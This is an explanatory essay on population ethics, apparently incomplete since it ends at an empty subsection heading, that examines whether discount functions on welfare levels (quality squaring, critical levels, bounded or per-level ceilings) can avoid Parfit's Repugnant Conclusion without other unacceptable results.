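# Discounting quality levels to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion

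## What is the Repugnant Conclusion, and why is it hard to avoid?

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people whose lives are excellent. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how many people should live and how good their lives should be. The philosopher Derek Parfit named it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) because he found it repugnant, and most philosophers agree with him. It is hard to avoid because it follows from a few principles that nearly everybody finds obvious, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of those principles too.

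Some replies use discounting. Their defenders grant that a poor but worthwhile life is good for the person who lives it, but they use a mathematical function to convert its value for that person into its contribution to the value of the whole population. If the function shrinks the contribution of poor lives, or of additional lives of the same quality, then even an endless supply of them may add up to less than the excellent lives do. Unlike the discounting of future costs and benefits in economics, this discounting doesn't depend on when a life is lived. How much such a function can achieve depends on why the conclusion is hard to avoid.

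### Quality levels and the total view

Greaves's *Population axiology* defines a population axiology as an ordering of states of affairs from better to worse, where the states may differ in how many people are ever born. The comparison covers all of history and holds everything apart from welfare fixed, so injustice or broken promises can't decide it. Because an axiology only ranks states of affairs, someone may think that one population is better than another and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about.

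To state such a ranking exactly, philosophers give each life a number, its quality level, which represents all the welfare in that life. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, sets zero at the point where a life is neither worth living nor worth ending. Lives above zero are good for those who live them, lives below zero are worse than nothing, and a barely good life is just above zero. Parfit pointed out that a life could be barely good because its ecstasies only just make up for its agonies, or because it is drab throughout. He asked readers to imagine the drab kind, and later wrote of lives with nothing in them but muzak and potatoes. He also doubted that anyone could measure welfare precisely. The exact numbers are therefore an idealisation, but a harmless one here, since a rule that fails with exact numbers will hardly do better with rough ones.

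The simplest ranking is the total view, on which a population is better the greater the sum of its members' welfare. If a population has n members with quality levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, its value is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

The view is much older than Parfit's objection to it. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that population should grow until total happiness is greatest, which may be well beyond the point where average happiness is greatest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* credits him with nearly seeing that this leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

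Suppose population A has 10 billion people, each at welfare level 100, for a total of one trillion, and everyone in population Z is at level 1. If Z has more than a trillion people, its total welfare is greater than A's, so the total view ranks Z as better. This remains true at lower levels if Z is large enough. At level 0.01, Z would need more than 100 trillion people, and at any level q above zero, however small, it would need more than a trillion divided by q. Parfit compared Z to a heap of milk bottles, each holding a single drop, which together hold more milk than a few full ones.

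As Derek Parfit stated it, the Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living".

The comparison between A and Z can test the total view even though nobody will ever face that choice. Parfit defended the use of such cases by distinguishing those that would require different laws of nature from those that are merely beyond our technical abilities. Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gets so much out of every resource that on the total view everyone else should be sacrificed for it, would require different laws, and Parfit thought we cannot imagine such a being's life. Z is only beyond our technical abilities. Anyone can imagine a drab life, and imagining Z only requires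 supposing that there are very many such lives. If the total view is wrong about Z, then its account of how quantity trades off against quality is wrong.

### The average view

An obvious way to avoid the conclusion is to adopt the average view, on which a population is better the higher its members' average welfare. A is then better than Z, whatever the size of Z, because its average is 100 and Z's is 1. But the average view has problems of its own, even with very small populations. Sider borrows a case from Parfit in which Adam and Eve are alone in the world, both at level 100. They can create a hundred people who would each live at level 99, without becoming worse off themselves. If they do, total welfare rises from 200 to 10,100, while the average falls from 100 to about 99.02. The average view therefore implies that creating these people would make the world worse, even though they would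 be almost as happy as Adam and Eve.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng sent a harsher case to Overcoming Bias, the blog that published *No Theory X in Shining Armour*. It starts with 100 million people at level 100 and adds 100 million more at level 80, whose presence lifts the original people to 110. The original people are better off and the new people have very good lives, yet the average drops from 100 to 95.

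The average view gives even worse results when some lives are below zero. Suppose that A already exists, and that we must add either 10 billion people at level 1 or one billion people at level −100, whose lives are torment. Adding the barely good lives would lower the average to 50.5, while adding the tormented lives would lower it only to about 81.8, so the average view favours adding the tormented lives. Greaves calls any verdict of this form, in which adding people with lives below zero is better than adding people with lives above it, the Sadistic Conclusion. The average view also recommends having children in a world Parfit describes, where most people already live far below zero and any children they have will suffer slightly less than their parents.

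These failures all arise because, on the average view, what a new life contributes depends on how well other people live, including people it will never affect. Sider repeats James Hudson's argument about a hermit who will interact with nobody. On the average view, whether it was right to create the hermit depends on the welfare of the ancient Egyptians. If they were numerous and flourishing, he lowers the average, and if they were numerous and wretched, he raises it. Sider calls this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

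### Three principles and a proof

Although two simple rules fail, Parfit hoped that a more sophisticated one would succeed, and he gave it the placeholder name Theory X. Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations?*, argued that no such theory exists. His proof relies on two principles about populations and one about the word "better".

- Mere Addition: adding a life worth living, with no effect on anyone else, does not make a population worse.
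- Non-Antiegalitarianism: between populations of equal size, one that is perfectly equal and has more total welfare is better.
- Transitivity: if x is better than y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

Population A has 10 billion people at level 100. Population A+ adds 100 trillion people at level 1 and leaves the original 10 billion as they were. The added people have lives worth living and affect no one else, so by Mere Addition A+ is not worse than A. The average level in A+ is about 1.01, because the original people make up only about one ten-thousandth of the population. Population E contains the same people as A+, but all of them are at level 1.02. E is perfectly equal and has a higher total than A+, so by Non-Antiegalitarianism it is better than A+.

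| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at level 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 billion at 100, and 100 trillion at level 1 | 101 trillion | about 1.01 |
| E | everyone in A+, all at level 1.02 | about 102 trillion | 1.02 |

If A were better than E, then by transitivity A would also be better than A+, since E is better than A+. That contradicts Mere Addition, so A is not better than E, even though everyone in A has an excellent life and everyone in E has a life that is barely good.

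The argument does not depend on the particular figures. Suppose n people live at any high level q, and let ε be any level above zero, however small. If m people are added at ε, the average becomes (nq + mε)/(n + m), which falls towards ε as m grows and is below 2ε once m exceeds n(q − 2ε)/ε. Everyone can then be equalised at 2ε, and the argument goes through as before. Ng's version began with a billion people at a billion units of welfare each and ended with everyone at 1.01.

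Parfit's version of the argument, the Mere Addition Paradox, takes more steps. The added group is only as large as the original one and not much worse off, and one round of adding and levelling leads to a population B, twice the size of A and with a somewhat lower quality of life. Repeating the round leads through C and D down to Z. Ng reaches Z in one round by making the added group enormous.

The proof shows only that E is not worse than A, which Ng regarded as bad enough to count as an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion. To show that E is better, one must also assume that any two populations are comparable, meaning that either one is better or they are equally good. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gets the stronger result another way. It starts with a million people at level 100, raises them all to 101, and adds 99 million people at level 1. Huemer considers this clearly an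 improvement because it benefits all the original people. Putting all 100 million people at level 3 is a further improvement by Non-Antiegalitarianism, so by transitivity a world of 100 million people at level 3 is better than a world of a million people at level 100.

A discount function gives each population a number and ranks populations by those numbers, so its ranking is transitive and any two populations can be compared. It therefore cannot avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up transitivity or by leaving A and E incomparable. By the proof, it must violate Mere Addition or Non-Antiegalitarianism somewhere. The average view violates Mere Addition, since the step from A to A+ lowers the average from 100 to about 1.01. So does Ng's own compromise, which multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that flattens out.

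### What it costs to give up a principle

Mere Addition is the principle most often rejected, and Greaves reports that many people are willing to give it up on reflection. It is weaker than it looks, because it does not imply that extra happy people make the world better. Even someone who sees no value in creating them can accept it. Rejecting it requires holding that their existence can make things worse. Parfit suggests thinking of A+ as a past state of the world, perhaps in the ninth century, with two groups who never knew of each other. The question is then whether it was bad in itself that the worse-off group ever lived, when their lives were worth living and they harmed nobody.

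An egalitarian may argue that A+ is worse than A because A+ contains inequality and A does not. Parfit agrees that the inequality is a bad feature of A+, but he denies that every way of removing it would be an improvement. It would be better if the worse-off people had been better off, but not if they had never existed. This seems right, and it removes the most natural reason for opposing Mere Addition.

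Huemer's version is harder to reject because the original people gain too. He supports it with what he calls the Modal Pareto Principle, on which one world is better than another if every being who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. One can object that a person who never exists has no interests to compare, so a life at level 1 cannot be preferable to no life at all. Huemer replies that this makes no difference, because the change is still better for everyone else if we ignore the added people.

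Fewer philosophers reject Non-Antiegalitarianism. Since the equal population also has the higher total, the principle can fail only if equality is bad in itself, or if welfare counts for more when it goes to people who are already well off. Many philosophers value equality and many others are indifferent to it, but, as Greaves remarks, nobody normally thinks that moving welfare from the worse off to the better off is a positive good. Parfit used the name "Elitist View" for the position that the fate of the best-off counts for more than the fate of the worst-off. He noted that it would apply to the actual world, where few of us would find it acceptable.

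A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have questioned transitivity instead. Huemer responds with the money pump argument. Suppose you prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, and you have x. You would pay a little each time to swap x for z, z for y, and y for x, which would leave you with x again and less money. Huemer has a second argument for readers who think a rational agent could simply decline to trade. But a view that ranks outcomes by assigning them numbers can't reject transitivity anyway.

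The impossibility theorems do not all depend on Mere Addition. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) proves a theorem from conditions that are, to its author's knowledge, logically weaker than those of earlier results. Greaves points out that some of the later theorems replace Mere Addition with a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion. Someone who accepts that adding worthwhile lives can be bad must still explain why it is never worse than adding lives of torment.

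### Accepting the conclusion

Each of these theorems has a premise that denies the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative of it. Greaves observes that the total view violates none of the other premises, so one can keep all the others by accepting the conclusion. Ng himself did so, and Huemer goes further, calling it "one of the few genuine, nontrivial theorems of ethics".

If they are right, something must explain why the conclusion seems so plainly false, and Ng's explanation is partiality. He asks readers to compare a world of one being with 100 billion units of welfare, a second of a billion people with 200 units each, and a third of a billion billion people with a thousandth of a unit each. Most people like the second best, and Ng suspects this is because it resembles their own world. From an impartial view, he thinks, if the second is better than the first, then the third is much better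 than the second. But this follows only for someone who prefers the second world to the first because of its greater total welfare. A person might instead prefer it because they dislike one being having everything, which gives them no reason to prefer the third world to the second.

Huemer lists more biases that could explain the intuition that Z is not better than A. People who compare the two tend to ask which they would rather live in, which leaves out the number of people in each. They also have no feeling for the size of large numbers, so a million and a billion make much the same impression. Parfit disagreed about this second bias. He thought that to imagine Z, we need only imagine a drab life and suppose that there are very many like it. Huemer is more convincing here, because we can easily suppose that there are very many such lives without having a sense of how much they amount to.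 Still, a bias that could have produced an intuition does not show that the intuition is false, and someone who has never been able to believe that Z is better than A may reasonably want more than an explanation of why they can't.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, argue that no plausible ranking avoids the conclusion, and that philosophers have missed this because they have looked at too few of its instances. The cases that count against the average view add new lives to a population that exists regardless. Suppose that a trillion people have already lived at level −1. Adding the 10 billion people of A raises the average to zero, while adding two trillion people at level 1 raises it to a third, so the average view prefers adding the barely good lives. This is a real problem for anyone who adopted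 the average view to escape such verdicts, although the view still ranks A above Z when each stands alone.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists, among them Zuber, Venkatesh, Ng, Greaves, Budolfson and Spears, agree that a minimally adequate theory need not avoid the conclusion, and that research in population ethics should stop treating avoiding it as the central goal. Some of them distrust the intuition against the conclusion, some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for it, and some doubt that the notion of a life worth living is clear enough for the question to have an answer. They also cite Parfit's late admission that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible. They do not endorse the conclusion, and they take no position on whether avoiding it is desirable.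 Blocking the conclusion may therefore still count in favour of a discount function, but it has to be weighed against any violation of Mere Addition or Non-Antiegalitarianism.

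## Is it enough to count low-quality lives for less?

The simplest discount function works on one life at a time. It passes each quality level through a function g, and then adds up the results:

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ).

If g(w) is w, we get the total view. If g(w) is w squared, a life at level 100 counts for 10,000 and a life at level 1 still counts for 1, so barely good lives lose most of their relative weight. One clear advantage of this approach over the average view is that a life's contribution depends only on how good that life is, so Hudson's hermit contributes the same amount however the ancient Egyptians fared.

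Unfortunately it doesn't block the Repugnant Conclusion. Population A, with 10 billion people at level 100, has a value of 10 billion × g(100). A population Z of N people at level 1 has a value of N × g(1). As long as g(1) is positive, Z is better than A once

N > 10 billion × g(100)/g(1).

The right-hand side is finite, so a large enough population exceeds it. The same reasoning works for any level ε above zero, with g(ε) in place of g(1). A steeper function requires a larger population, as the following table shows, but the Repugnant Conclusion sets no limit on the size of Z.

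| Function g(w) | People at level 1 that Z must exceed to be better than A |
|---|---|
| √w | 100 billion |
| w (the total view) | 1 trillion |
| w² | 100 trillion |
| w³ | 10 quadrillion |
| eʷ − 1 | about 1.6 × 10⁵³ |

Squaring also violates Non-Antiegalitarianism. It gives one person at level 100 and another at level 0 a combined value of 10,000, but gives two people at level 60 only 7,200, although they are equal and have more total welfare. Ng's proof showed that a function must violate either that principle or Mere Addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but a violation isn't enough, since squaring still leads to that conclusion. Someone who wants to favour the worse off would instead use a concave g, such as the square root, and Z would then overtake A at a tenth of the size that the total view requires.

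Discounting by quality falls short partly because the intuition behind it has two parts. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, describes them as the thought that a life of muzak and potatoes does not count for very much, and the thought that adding more and more such lives should not amount to much either. A function of quality can express the first thought by making g(1) tiny, but it cannot express the second, because a tiny positive number, added often enough, exceeds any finite total.

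### Critical levels

The proof assumes that g(1), the value of a barely good life, is positive, so it doesn't apply to functions that make this value zero or negative. Such functions have a critical level, a quality level above zero that a life must exceed for its existence to add value.

Suppose that the critical level is 10, and that a life at a level w above zero counts for w − 10 or zero, whichever is greater. Lives below zero have to keep their negative value, since otherwise a life of torment would count for nothing. A is then worth 10 billion × 90, or 900 billion, and Z is worth nothing, however many people it contains at level 1. But a life at level 11 counts for 1, so any population of more than 900 billion people at level 11 is better than A. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, calls this a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion, with lives just above the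 critical level in place of lives just above zero.

Versions of the view differ in how they value lives between zero and the critical level. On the version just described, which Parfit calls the Neutral Critical View, these lives have no value or disvalue for the world. A population at level 9.9 is therefore no better than an equally large population at level 0.1, which he suggests calling the Callous Conclusion. The implication is worse still when the same people exist in both outcomes. Ten billion people could lose nearly everything that made their lives worth living, and the function would give both outcomes the same value. That violates the Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better if it is better for some people and worse for none. The function cannot avoid this by applying the critical level only to whether it is good to create people and counting benefits to people who exist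 anyway in full, because g depends only on a life's final quality level, not on whether the person would have existed anyway.

The other version lets the value of lives below the critical level become negative. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed it in 1984, under the name critical-level utilitarianism, and later developed it with Walter Bossert. It subtracts the critical level c from every life and adds up the differences:

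V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

With c at 10, a life at level 1 counts for −9, so Z gets worse as it grows. A gain of one unit counts the same at every level, so the formula avoids the Callous Conclusion and satisfies the Pareto principle. But a population at level 11 is still better than A if it has more than 900 billion people.

Ng's three populations show how these functions differ. A+ is A plus 100 trillion people at level 1, and E has the same people as A+, all at level 1.02.

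| Value of a life above zero | A | A+ | E | Principle violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 100 trillion | 200 trillion | about 104 trillion | Non-Antiegalitarianism |
| max(0, w − 10) | 0.9 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 0 | Non-Antiegalitarianism |
| w − 10 | 0.9 trillion | about −899 trillion | about −898 trillion | Mere Addition |

Squaring ranks E above A, so it violates a principle and still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Both critical-level functions rank A above E. The neutral one does this by ranking the equal population E below the unequal A+, even though E has more total welfare, and the subtracting one does it by counting the 100 trillion added lives as a disaster. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, reports that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson openly accept this second implication. They argue that if we must choose between avoiding the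 Repugnant Conclusion and keeping Mere Addition, we must give up Mere Addition.

Blackorby and Donaldson's approach can also transform quality. In critical-level generalized utilitarianism, each life counts for g(w) − g(c), where g flattens out so that gains to the worse off matter more. If g is the square root and c is 10, a life at level 100 counts for about 6.84 and a life at level 11 for about 0.154. A population at level 11 then ranks above A once it exceeds about 443 billion people, roughly half the number needed without the transform. The critical level alone blocks the original conclusion, while the concern for equality built into g reduces the population needed to reach the weaker one.

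### The Sadistic Conclusion

Subtracting a critical level, like taking the average, can favour adding lives of torment over adding lives worth living, which is the verdict that Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. With c at 10, one person at level −100 counts for −110, and thirteen people at level 1 count for −117. It would therefore be better to create one person whose life is torment than thirteen people whose lives are worth living. In general, adding p people at level −a is better than adding q people at a positive level b below c whenever

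q > p(a + c)/(c − b).

For any a, however terrible, and any number p of victims, some q satisfies this. Arrhenius also defines a Strong Sadistic Conclusion, which does not refer to an existing population. Under this conclusion, for any population whose members all have negative welfare, there is a worse one whose members all have positive welfare. With c at 10, a world of more than 110 billion people at level 9 would be worse than a world of a billion people at level −100. Even the average view avoids this result, because a population whose lives are all above zero has an average above zero.

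Another case is perhaps more damaging because it involves no torment or enormous numbers. Arrhenius imagines people who could remain childless or have children who would make them happier. Suppose that a couple would both be at level 8 without children, and that with three children all five family members would be at level 9. Everyone in the family would be better off than anyone in the childless couple, welfare would be perfectly equal, and both the total and the average would be higher. Yet subtracting the critical level of 10 from each person's welfare gives the childless outcome −4 and the family −5, which makes the family the worse outcome.

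Parfit thought the word "sadistic" was unfair, since people who hold this view would regret the existence of anyone in torment, but he still could not see how the view could be true.

### Can a higher critical level help?

Defenders of critical levels have an answer to the weaker Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit reports that the philosopher John Broome supposes lives at the critical level would be "reasonably good", and grants that this would make the conclusion significantly less repugnant. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson can give the same defence, since their critical level is supposed to represent a reasonably acceptable quality of life. If everyone in the vast population lives reasonably well, it is easier to accept that this population is better than A.

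This is a good partial answer, but it requires a high critical level, and a higher level makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse. Suppose we raise c from 10 to 50 so that lives at level 51 are comfortably good. A person at level −100 now counts for −150, and sixteen people at level 40 count for −160. On this view, it is better to create the tormented person than sixteen people whose lives are close to reasonably good. In the neutral version, a higher level instead widens the range in which the quality of people's lives makes no difference. Cowen sees the same dilemma: if the level is low, we face a Repugnant Conclusion with lives just above it, and if it is high, we fail to count valuable lives.

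Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, defends critical levels by questioning whether the Sadistic Conclusion is so bad. On this defence, the conclusion only ranks one bad outcome below another, without implying that anything bad is good. Subramanian quotes Stuart Armstrong, who compares creating a huge underclass whose lives are barely worth living with creating a single victim whose life falls just short of that. If creating the underclass is bad at all, some other bad outcome must be less bad, and creating the victim may be one.

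The defence is persuasive for Armstrong's case, because a person at level −0.1 is hardly worse off than a person at level 0.1. But the formula also implies the Sadistic Conclusion when the victims are far below zero, such as a billion people at level −100. The defence also assumes that it is bad to create people whose lives are good for them and who harm nobody, which the critic denies.

Subramanian proposes a compromise for people who dislike both conclusions, setting the critical level c at a weighted average of two thresholds. Lives above the lower threshold are better than barely worth living, and lives above the higher one are decent. The weights reflect how much the evaluator minds endorsing lives that are less than decent, compared with refusing to endorse lives that deserve it. This is a reasonable way to choose c, similar to trading off average income against equality, but it doesn't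 remove the conflict. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proved that subtracting a critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the level is positive and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion only if it is zero, so every compromise above zero still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion.

### A test for any discount function

Critical-level views change which lives add value. Above the critical level, however, value still increases in proportion to population, so the Repugnant Conclusion returns there. To avoid it at every positive level without giving any worthwhile life a value of zero or less, a discount must make each life's contribution depend on how many other lives there are.

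A function of this kind avoids the Repugnant Conclusion for lives at Z's quality level if the value of a population of such lives stays below A's, however many people it contains. No population of that quality is then better than A. If the value exceeds A's at any population size, the Repugnant Conclusion follows for that quality level.

It isn't enough for value to grow slowly. The natural logarithm is a famously slow function, so suppose that n people who all live at level w have a value of

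V = w × ln(1 + n).

Multiplying a large population by ten then adds only about 2.3w to its value. A's value is 100 × ln(1 + 10¹⁰), or about 2,303. For Z at level 1 to do better, ln(1 + n) must exceed 2,303, which takes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people. At level 0.01, it takes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. No universe like ours could hold so many people, but both numbers are finite, and Z is better than A once its population exceeds the number for its level. A slower function, such as the logarithm of a logarithm, would only increase the number of people Z needs.

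A function needs a ceiling, a finite value that lives of a given quality can together approach but not exceed. Parfit illustrates the idea with the sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which increases with every term but never rises above one. He calls theories of this kind Diminishing Value Views and finds them less implausible than critical levels. However, he prefers a lexical view, which sets no ceiling but ranks enough excellent lives above any number of much poorer ones.

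Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, prove which rankings in a large class avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Rankings in this class give n people who all live at level w a value of f(n) × (w − γ), where f never decreases as n grows and γ is a reference level. The class includes the total view, the average view and critical-level utilitarianism. If γ is positive, the ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in the way that critical levels do. If γ is zero or less, it avoids the conclusion if and only if f is bounded by some ceiling.

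The proof is short when γ is zero. If f has no bound, then for any population of n people at a high level ξ, and any low level ε, we can choose m so large that f(m) × ε exceeds f(n) × ξ. If f is bounded, it approaches some limit f*. We can choose n large enough that f(n) is too close to f* for any increase in numbers to make up for the gap between ξ and ε. The theorem also holds under any continuous, increasing transform of the quality levels that keeps zero at zero. This confirms more generally that functions such as w² and w³ are irrelevant to the problem.

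Even with a bounded function, Z can be better than A if A's population of 10 billion is far below the ceiling. Suppose f(n) is roughly n for populations of A's size and levels off at 10 trillion. A is then worth about one trillion, while people at level 1 can be worth almost 10 trillion, so a large enough Z is better than A. The function still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit defined it, because much larger populations of excellent lives are better than any Z at level 1. But anyone who finds it repugnant that Z is better than this A needs a lower ceiling.

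A ceiling by itself doesn't avoid the Sadistic Conclusion either. Bossert and colleagues show that every ranking in their class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it has what they call the limit property. A ranking has this property if, as we add more and more people at one level to a fixed group, it comes to rank the result like a population in which everyone is at about that level, so that the original group stops mattering. Rankings without this property can avoid both conclusions. Sider's does, because a few excellent lives keep their weight in it however many others there are.

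### Bounds on the value of welfare

Cowen argues that the need for a ceiling is part of a wider problem about weighing values against each other. He states four axioms for a ranking of societies. It must rank every pair of outcomes, and it must treat total welfare as one thing that matters. No single value may outweigh all the others merely by being present in a large enough quantity (value pluralism). And no value may become vanishingly unimportant at the margin, so a large enough addition to it can always make up for a small loss of something else.

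No ranking satisfies all four. Suppose a society's culture and dignity stay fixed at a low level while its total welfare grows. Value pluralism requires the society's overall value to have an upper bound, because otherwise welfare would eventually outweigh everything else. An increasing sequence with an upper bound converges, so further additions of welfare eventually add almost no value. For example, if welfare's contribution must stay below 1,000 points and has already reached 999, all the welfare that could ever be added is worth less than one point, and no amount of it can compensate for losing one point of culture.

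Cowen considers the last of the four axioms the least compelling. Giving it up allows one value to become irrelevant in extreme cases, while giving up pluralism allows one value to make all the others irrelevant. This is a fair reason to prefer a ceiling to the Repugnant Conclusion, but he doubts that ceilings solve the underlying problem, because similar cases arise with no additional people to discount. In one, a windfall could make either twenty million people fantastically happy or everyone's chair very slightly more comfortable. If there are enough people, improving the chairs produces more total welfare. A ceiling on the value of barely good lives does not help here, because everyone involved already exists and lives well.

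Another of his cases, Methuselah's Paradox, compares two lives that one person could have, two hundred years of ecstatic and profound happiness or a vastly longer life of muzak and potatoes. If a life's quality level is the sum of the welfare in its years, then 100,000 years at a thousandth of a unit each add up to level 100. That life would count as excellent, and a discount function wouldn't discount it at all. Someone who uses quality levels to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion therefore needs an account of lifetime welfare that doesn't simply add up the years.

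Cowen (2001), in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, later suggested limiting the populations we compare instead. The Repugnant Conclusion lets us fix the quality of life in Z first and choose its size afterwards, so a finite number can have the effect of an infinite one, much as the promised utility of heaven does in Pascal's Wager. If we had to name a largest possible population in advance, the conclusion might not follow, and steeper functions of quality would make a difference. With a limit of 50 trillion people, the total view still ranks some populations at level 1 above A, but squaring quality does not, because that would require 100 trillion people. Even with squaring, however, 25 trillion lives at level 2 would overtake A. The limit would also have to come from facts about matter and energy, and we can't use such facts to judge whether a ranking would be right about larger populations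 if they were possible.

The philosopher Larry Temkin proposed a cap on value itself. As Cowen reports it, Temkin's *Inequality* (1993) limits the number of "points" that total welfare can earn in a ranking that also gives points for other values. One function with this shape gives a population with total welfare T

1,000 × T/(T + 1 trillion) points.

A, with a total of one trillion, gets 500 points for welfare. Suppose it also gets 600 for other values such as culture and justice, and Z gets only 50 for those. A's score is then 1,100, while Z's stays below 1,050 however large Z is.

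Cowen objects that a cap makes the value of our own lives depend on distant strangers. If A were alone in the universe, its people would add 500 points for welfare. If we then discovered other planets with a total welfare of 99 trillion, the same people would add only about a tenth of a point. This is the hermit's problem again, and it is serious. Cowen also claims that a cap conflicts with Mere Addition. This overstates the case, because Mere Addition only says that adding a worthwhile life doesn't make things worse, and under this function every such life still adds a little.

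Temkin's cap relies heavily on the other values. Without them, only the welfare score matters, and it rises whenever total welfare rises, so it ranks populations exactly as the total view does. With two trillion people at level 1, Z would score about 667 points and A would score 500. The cap is the same for every quality of life, so Z can exceed A's score while staying below it. If welfare is all that counts, barely good lives need a lower cap than excellent ones.

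## What if each quality level has its own ceiling?

If each quality level has its own ceiling, the total value of barely good lives has a lower cap than that of excellent lives. Parfit sketches such a view in a footnote to his 2016 paper. On this view, a life worth living always makes the world better, but it adds less the more people exist at the same level of well-being.

The idea appeared before the footnote, in *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit listed seven views about the relative value of quality and quantity. They run from the total view, on which only quantity counts, to views on which only quality counts. On the fifth, the value of extra quantity shrinks towards zero as quantity grows, and the total value of quantity has an upper limit that is higher when the quality of life is higher. Shrinking amounts can still add up without limit, so he contrasted 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on,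 whose sum has no limit, with 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, whose sum never reaches 2. Parfit does not say in the book whether people at other levels count towards a level's limit. The footnote is more definite, since it mentions only people at the same level.

Parfit didn't pursue the fifth view. He thought it more plausible than the similar Limited Quantity View, which sets one limit for everyone and treats today's population as having in effect reached it. But he saw hardly any practical difference between the two for populations as large as ten billion, so he discussed the simpler one. He then rejected it, mainly because he could not believe that suffering matters less the more of it there is. *What's really wrong with the Limited Quantity View* (2001) argues that his case against the view fails, then offers a more general objection that defeats it and many other utilitarian views.

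Ignoring the difference between a shared ceiling and separate ones was fair for the outcomes Parfit was comparing, because everyone in each population has the same quality of life. The difference matters a great deal when quality of life varies within a population.

### A formula for separate ceilings

Parfit gave no formula for the view, but his example of halves and quarters suggests one. The first life at level q counts for q, the next for rq, the next for r²q, and so on, where r is a number between 0 and 1. The n lives at that level are then worth

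q + rq + r²q + … + rⁿ⁻¹q = q(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

and the value of the population is the sum of these amounts over all the levels that have anyone in them. As n grows, rⁿ approaches zero, so the ceiling for level q is q/(1 − r). Ng used the same series, as Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, sets out, but he applied it to the population as a whole. The formula covers only lives above zero, since Parfit's objection about suffering rules out treating misery in the same way.

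If r is 1/2, the ceiling is twice the quality level. Population A is worth just under 200. Population Z can't be worth more than 2 if its people are at level 1, or 0.02 if they are at level 0.01, so it is worth less than A at any size.

The formula also satisfies Mere Addition, because a new life above zero always adds some value. It violates Non-Antiegalitarianism, as Ng's proof implies it must, because it assigns a value of about 202 to the unequal population A+ and only about 2.04 to the equal population E.

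Setting r to 1/2 discounts very steeply, since it makes one person at level 3 better than any number of people at level 1. Anyone who dislikes this can move r closer to 1. If r is one ten-billionth less than 1, the ceiling for each level equals the full value of 10 billion lives at that level. A is then worth about 632 billion and Z at level 1 can't exceed 10 billion, so A is still much better. Using 1/2 makes the arithmetic easier, but the problems below arise with either value.

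### Harm that improves the outcome

With r at 1/2, the formula values two people at level 10 at 10 + 5 = 15. If one of them drops to level 9, each is the only person at their level, so both lives count in full and the total rises to 19. The formula ranks this as an improvement even though one person is worse off and nobody is better off, which violates the Pareto principle. The same thing happens if that person drops to any other level above 5.

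Larger populations make the problem worse, because the last person at a crowded level adds almost nothing. With eleven people at level 10, the eleventh adds 10/1,024, or about 0.01. If that person fell to level 1, they would add 1. In A, the formula would count almost any harm to one person as an improvement if it left them at an empty level above zero. The gentler value of r reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One of A's people could still fall from 100 to anything above about 37, and the outcome would count as better.

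The same problem arises without a geometric series. On any view with a separate ceiling for each quality level, later lives at a level must eventually add less value than the first. If the first life at a slightly lower level would add nearly as much as the first life at this one, then moving someone from the crowded level down to the empty one raises the total.

Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, requires any acceptable ranking to satisfy the Pareto principle, that value rises when some people are better off and nobody is worse off. It's hard to see what could justify giving up this principle. The Neutral Critical View also violates it, but only by treating some losses as making no difference, whereas separate ceilings can make a loss count as a gain.

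The formula fails an even weaker test, which Arrhenius calls the Egalitarian Dominance Condition. Under this condition, if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, then the equal population is better. Arrhenius considers this "as uncontroversial as it gets in population axiology". But the formula gives ten people at level 100 a value of just under 200, and ten people at levels 21, 22, 23 and so on up to 30 a value of 255. It therefore ranks the second population higher, even though everyone in it is at least 70 units worse off than everyone in the first.

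Ceilings don't have to break this condition. The formula's ceilings rise with quality and no population ever reaches them, so ten people at level 101 are always worth more than ten at level 100. Arrhenius argues that Cowen's value pluralism does break the condition, because once a population has reached the maximum value for welfare, making everyone in it better off adds nothing. The formula also breaks the condition, but because it assigns more value when people are spread over more levels.

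### Barely good lives that differ slightly

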